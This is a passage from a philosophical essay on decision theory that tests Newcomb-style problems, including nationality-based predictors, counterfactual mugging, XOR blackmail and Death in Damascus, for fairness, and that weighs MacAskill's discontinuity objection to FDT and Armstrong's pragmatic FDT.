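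Demski suggested in the discussion of MacAskill's essay that Newcomb problems fall into two overlapping classes. In an evidential Newcomb problem, the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box. In a functional one, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. The original problem with a simulating predictor is both, the transparent version is only functional, and the nationality version is only evidential. Demski thinks Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably want FDT to two-box in the nationality version, though he shares the worry that FDT two-boxes more often than one would like.

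He also thinks nationality may not be completely independent of the decision. Suppose a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children shaped how they and the agent make choices. If the agent's reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too, and the share of Scots who one-box would be slightly different. In the example above, a fall from 90% to 80% would still leave most Scots one-boxing, so the predictor would presumably still fill their boxes.

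The link would be much stronger if every Scot ran the same program, because a change in its output would change what all Scots do. Even then the case would fail the policy test, since an English copy of the program would find an empty box.

### Kinds of proxy

A predictor who fills a box in advance must rely on something that already exists, whether that is a passport or a complete scan of the agent's brain. A problem passes the policy test if agents with the same policy are equally likely to have the feature the predictor reads. Whether they are depends on how the feature is linked to the decision.

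| Feature | Link to the decision | Agents with the same policy but different prospects | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality or a gene | A fixed trait that correlates with it | A Scottish and an English one-boxer | Fail |
| Favourite colour | Helps to cause it | Two people who leave a green box behind, only one of whom loves green | Fail |
| Facial expression | A trace of the decision process | Two people who would pay, only one of whom looks sincere | Usually fail |
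| Past conduct | Comes from earlier decisions | Two one-boxers with different histories | Fail, unless the problem includes the history |
| Signs of a theory | Points to how the agent decides | Two people who two-box, only one of whom accepts CDT | Fail |

*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* describes a problem by Caspar Oesterheld in which a study has found a certain gene in most two-boxers and in no one-boxers. The predictor looks only at an agent's DNA and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the gene is absent. The study's findings are enough to show that the problem is unfair, because two-boxers with the gene get $1,000 and those without it get $1,001,000. The findings show no such difference among one-boxers, who have all received $1,000,000 so far. But the predictor's rule allows for a one-boxer with the gene, who would get nothing.

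*Did EDT get it right all along?* asks whether a common cause like this changes an agent's decision theory, its utility function or the information it has. The answer matters for EDT because, if the gene works by making people want the extra $1,000, the tickle defence lets an EDT agent two-box. The policy test gives the same result in all three cases, as long as someone without the gene could arrive at the same policy by another route.

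In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor paints the clear box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. A love of green is more closely tied to the choice than nationality is, because it helps cause the choice. But people who love green sometimes leave the green box behind anyway. They then find the opaque box empty, while people indifferent to green who make the same choice get the million. The case would be fair only if everyone who loved green took both boxes and everyone else took one.

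Facial expressions are harder to classify because they can come from the decision process itself. In the discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a commenter argued that FDT wouldn't pay a human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the driver goes by facial expressions, which correlate with the agent's decision but aren't the result of running the agent's algorithm. Another participant replied that a human driver can probably predict the agent fairly well if the agent is a human who can only approximate FDT.

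Whatever FDT recommends, the result of the policy test depends on whether equally reliable payers look equally sincere to the driver. Suppose she recognises 99% of open-faced payers and 80% of stony-faced ones, with the payoffs used earlier. Open-faced payers then lose $10,990 on average and stony-faced payers lose $200,800. The gap would shrink as the driver got better at reading stony faces, and the case would pass the test if she read both kinds of face equally well.

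The commenter suspected that the driver detects what agents believe they will do. If so, an agent could pay $50 to implant a temporary false belief that it will give the driver $100. It would then get the lift and refuse to pay. An agent with the same policy of refusing but an accurate view of itself would stay in the desert. This version is unfair even if every face shows its owner's beliefs perfectly.

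MacAskill's predictor might instead know how the agent acted in the past. The case fails the policy test if the problem begins with the present choice, because two agents that would both one-box now can have different histories. It can pass if the problem includes the earlier choices, because a policy then covers them too. The case can pass the all-problems test if every agent has faced the same earlier problems, because agents that behave alike in every problem would then have the same record, apart from any effects of chance.

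In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, an N-gram predictor guesses a player's next move from the last few moves. Taken alone, the tenth round fails the policy test because two players with the same policy for that round can have played different openings and so face different guesses. The whole series passes because the guesses depend only on moves that the players' policies and chance produced.

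A problem is unfair if its payoffs depend on signs of which decision theory an agent accepts, even if those signs are reliable. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is correct. The law would punish a person who believes in FDT but always acts as CDT recommends, and spare a person who follows FDT without having heard of it. A blog post in which someone says they never pay in Parfit's hitchhiker reveals a policy instead. But a driver who relies on such posts will still treat two people who never pay differently if only one of them has blogged about it.

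### The standard cases with a nationality predictor

The remaining standard cases also work with a predictor who looks only at nationality. In the next table, she fills the transparent box for Scots, because most Scots would one-box on seeing it full. In counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, she expects Scots to pay and the English to refuse. Death expects Scots to stay in Damascus and the English to flee to Aleppo. The blackmail figures leave out termite damage, which doesn't depend on nationality or policy.

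| Case | Policy | Scottish agent | English agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | One-box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| | Two-box whatever it sees | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay on tails | $4,950 on average | −$50 on average |
| | Refuse | $5,000 on average | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay on receiving the letter | −$900 on average | −$100 on average |
| | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
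| Death in Damascus | Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| | Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

All four cases now fail the policy test. They also fail the all-problems test, because a Scot and an English person can behave alike in every problem.

With transparent boxes, the action test's verdict still depends on whether taking a full box and taking an empty one count as different acts.

Counterfactual mugging still fails the action test, because on heads a Scot and an English person both do nothing but only the Scot gets $10,000. In this version, paying costs everyone $50 on average, since the prize doesn't depend on whether the agent would pay. Yet if the two groups are the same size, and 90% of Scots and 10% of the English would pay, payers average $4,450 and refusers $500, so a record of past results would make paying look very profitable.

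XOR blackmail still passes the action test, and it is the only one of the four that passes under every description of the acts. But a Scottish payer gets the letter whenever his house has no termites (90% of the time), while an English payer gets it only when his house has them (10% of the time). The Scottish payer therefore pays $900 on average and the English payer $100.

The proxy also makes some of the blackmailer's letters false. With 1,000 homeowners of each nationality and the same 90% and 10% rates of paying, she sends 1,000 letters. Ten go to English people who have termites and pay, and 90 go to Scots who have no termites and refuse. In those 100 cases, neither of the letter's two statements is true.

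An EDT agent that knew only the overall record would still pay. Of the 820 recipients who pay, 10 have termites, and of the 180 who refuse, 90 do. Payers therefore lose about $13,200 on average and refusers $500,000. But a recipient who knows that the blackmailer predicts from nationality can work out that every Scottish recipient has a sound house and every English recipient has termites. Paying is then no evidence about termites, so EDT recommends refusing.

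Death in Damascus changes the most. If Death were infallible, an agent could survive only by tossing a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee. If Death instead predicts from nationality, Scots survive by fleeing and the English by staying, so the problem is unfair but no longer hostile. For anyone who knows Death's rule, following CDT's advice now leads to survival, and the advice is stable because the agent's own plans are no longer evidence about where Death will be.

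In all these cases, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT choose alike if they know their nationality and the predictor's rule.

### MacAskill's discontinuity argument

Yudkowsky and Soares base FDT's different advice about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion on a difference between "predictor-like" and "lesion-like" things. MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between the two. He starts with a physical process S, such as a lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. His argument has these steps:

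1. If S alone puts the money in the box, FDT recommends two-boxing.
2. If a full predictor puts the money there, FDT recommends one-boxing.
3. A series of tiny changes leads from S to a full predictor.
4. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change must therefore switch FDT's recommendation.
5. It is very implausible that a tiny physical change could affect whether someone ought to one-box.

He describes two such series. In one, another agent looks at S and fills the box if it sees that S will make the person one-box. The agent may have no idea what it is doing at first, then understand a little more at each step. In the other series, S itself becomes more complicated until it is a predictor.

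The fourth step follows from the first three if FDT recommends one of the two acts at every point. The second step is doubtful for some members of the first series. A commenter called Vaniver objected that FDT recommends one-boxing only if S depends on the output of the agent's decision function. When an assistant checks for a lesion and then fills a box, the lesion determines what goes in the box, however well the assistant understands the job. FDT could therefore recommend two-boxing throughout that series. The policy test also gives the same result for the assistant and the lesion, since in both cases a person with the lesion and a person without it can have the same policy but different payoffs.

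The second series avoids this objection because the process eventually contains a model of the agent. Most replies to this series reject its fifth step. Vaniver compared the switch to choosing between two hotels. If the price of one rises a penny at a time, a single penny eventually changes which is the better choice. Demski observed that CDT has similar switches, since a small change in the probability of a causal structure can change which act has the better expected effects.

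These comparisons work only if the value of each act also changes gradually. Let $d$ be the probability that the contents of the box follow whatever the agent's decision function recommends. With the remaining probability, something else settles the contents. For FDT, the advantage of one-boxing in dollars is then

$$1{,}000{,}000d - 1{,}000.$$

FDT's advice switches at $d = 0.001$, and near that point the two acts differ by only a few dollars, so the switch should be no more troubling than the choice of hotel. But if one tiny change took $d$ from 0 to 1, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to $999,000, and the comparison with hotel prices would fail.

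Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens subjunctive dependence, which suggests that $d$ can take intermediate values, but they don't say how to calculate it for a half-finished predictor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of when algorithms are similar. MacAskill's argument shows that FDT's advice must switch somewhere, but without such a theory we can't tell whether the switch is abrupt in the way that would count against FDT.

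### Armstrong's pragmatic FDT

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one would not, and omits it whenever an ordinary one would show it. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the calculators run different algorithms. If its meaning is reversed abroad, they run the same one. MacAskill thinks the answer depends entirely on how one interprets the symbols, and that FDT's recommendation is therefore indeterminate even when the predictor simulates the agent.

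Armstrong answered both objections in July 2026 with a version of FDT that he calls pragmatic. He doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. Instead, he asks whether relabelling the inputs and outputs of one function turns it into the other. If $\varphi$ is the relabelling, functions $f$ and $g$ match when

$$g(\varphi(x)) = \varphi(f(x))$$

for every input $x$ that the relabelling covers. The two calculators match because one can add or remove the minus sign. A relabelling can ignore details, so two ways of pressing the same keys may count as one input, and it need not cover everything the two systems do.

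A match affects the agent's choice only if the agent has good reason to believe it exists and can gain by acting on it. The agent starts with what CDT would recommend for each input, then works out how well those choices would do if the match holds and whether different choices would do better. If it finds no match that it can exploit, it follows CDT. This requirement also answers MacAskill's worry that part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's algorithm, because nobody has found a match of that kind that an agent could use.

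In Armstrong's gene case, the gene correlates with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The agent could exploit this correlation only if its decision were linked to its gene, and it could confirm such a link only by finding situations in which the gene changed with the decision. No such situations exist, so the agent two-boxes and hopes it has the right gene.

He then works through a series of predictors like MacAskill's.

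| Predictor | Pragmatic FDT's advice | Usual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Two-box | $1,001,000 for Scots, $1,000 for the English |
| Shrewd human | Usually two-box | $1,000 |
| Simulates the agent | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates an agent that can detect simulations | One-box if simulated, two-box if real | $1,001,000 |

Armstrong thinks a Scot who one-boxes against the nationality predictor is overestimating how clever the predictor is. He expects Scots to start two-boxing as they realise this, and to do best while she still expects them to one-box. He also advises two-boxing if Scots one-box because they follow something like FDT, as long as the predictor identifies the algorithm without responding to its decision. A commenter on MacAskill's essay thought FDT might recommend one-boxing if Scotland were known for following FDT. Armstrong and the commenter can both be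 right, about different predictors. The predictor's forecast depends on FDT's output if she fills the box because she has worked out that FDT recommends one-boxing in this problem, but not if she fills it for Scots out of habit.

Armstrong also asks whether an English person could get rich by faking a Scottish accent. This works only if the accent fools the predictor, which would mean the predictor is really going by accent. The fairness verdict would also change if faking an accent is an act in the problem and everyone can do it equally well. An agent's policy would then specify whether to fake the accent, and two agents with the same policy would have the same prospects.

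The shrewd human has a good instinct for who will one-box. An agent would like her to know that it will one-box if she is perceptive enough to see this and two-box otherwise, but Armstrong thinks this is hard to convey. His advice to two-box needs more support, because at these stakes even a weak link between the agent's disposition and her prediction favours one-boxing. If a disposition to one-box makes her even 0.2 percentage points more likely to fill the box, the agent gains $2,000 on average and loses $1,000. Two-boxing is better only if her instinct responds almost entirely to features that would stay the same whatever the agent had decided.

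In the last row, the predictor runs the agent's program correctly but forecasts wrongly, because the simulated agent and the real one receive different inputs. This case passes the policy test if the signs that reveal the simulation count as observations. A policy then specifies what to do with and without those signs, and every agent that one-boxes only when it sees them gets $1,001,000.

Armstrong's series makes the switches in FDT's advice less mysterious, because an agent could state a reason for each. It also changes where the advice switches. MacAskill asks how a tiny change in a physical process could matter, while Armstrong's agent responds to what it can find out and use. Armstrong accepts that agents with different abilities will rightly choose differently. However, the theory then relies on judgement about which matches are likely to be real, and Armstrong concedes that this could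 amount to using human judgement to do what the algorithm should do. His examples are also too far apart to show how quickly the advantage of one-boxing grows between a shrewd human predictor and a simulator.

### Where the advice and the fairness verdict change

Mixing two predictors gives intermediate cases. Suppose the predictor perfectly simulates the agent with probability $d$ and otherwise fills the box only if the agent is Scottish. She chooses between these methods at random, regardless of who the agent is. Scottish one-boxers always find a full box, while English one-boxers find one with probability $d$. Scottish two-boxers find one with probability $1-d$, and English two-boxers never do.

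| Chance of simulation (d) | Scottish one-boxer's average | English one-boxer's average | Gain from one-boxing for either nationality | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | Fail |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 | Fail |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $499,000 | Fail |
| 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $989,000 | Fail |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 | Pass |

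The gain column compares the average payoffs of the two policies. It is also FDT's estimate of the advantage of one-boxing, so FDT recommends one-boxing when $d$ is above 0.001. CDT recommends two-boxing in every row.

The problem becomes gradually fairer as $d$ rises, since the payoff gap between a Scot and an English person with the same policy is $1{,}000{,}000(1-d)$ dollars. But the policy test is pass/fail, and the problem passes only when $d$ reaches 1. FDT's advice switches to one-boxing near $d = 0$, so for almost all values of $d$ between 0 and 1, one-boxing is the better policy in a problem that is still unfair to the English.

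The two results differ because they depend on different properties of the predictor. FDT's advice depends on how much the box's contents would change if the agent's policy changed but its nationality stayed the same, whereas the policy test depends on how much they would change if the agent's nationality changed but its policy stayed the same. Either amount can be large when the other is small. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box, the contents depend on neither policy nor nationality, so the problem is perfectly fair even though one-boxing gains nothing.

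Reporting the size of the gap avoids the need for a cutoff. Relaxing the policy test to allow small gaps, so that a problem with $d$ at 0.99 counts as nearly fair, would require someone to choose one, and a tiny change in the predictor could still move a problem across it. In the nationality mixture, the size of the gap also shows how far the trait could distort a comparison of two theories. If all the followers of one theory were Scottish and all the followers of the other were English, a $d$ of 0.99 would give the first group an unearned lead of $10,000.
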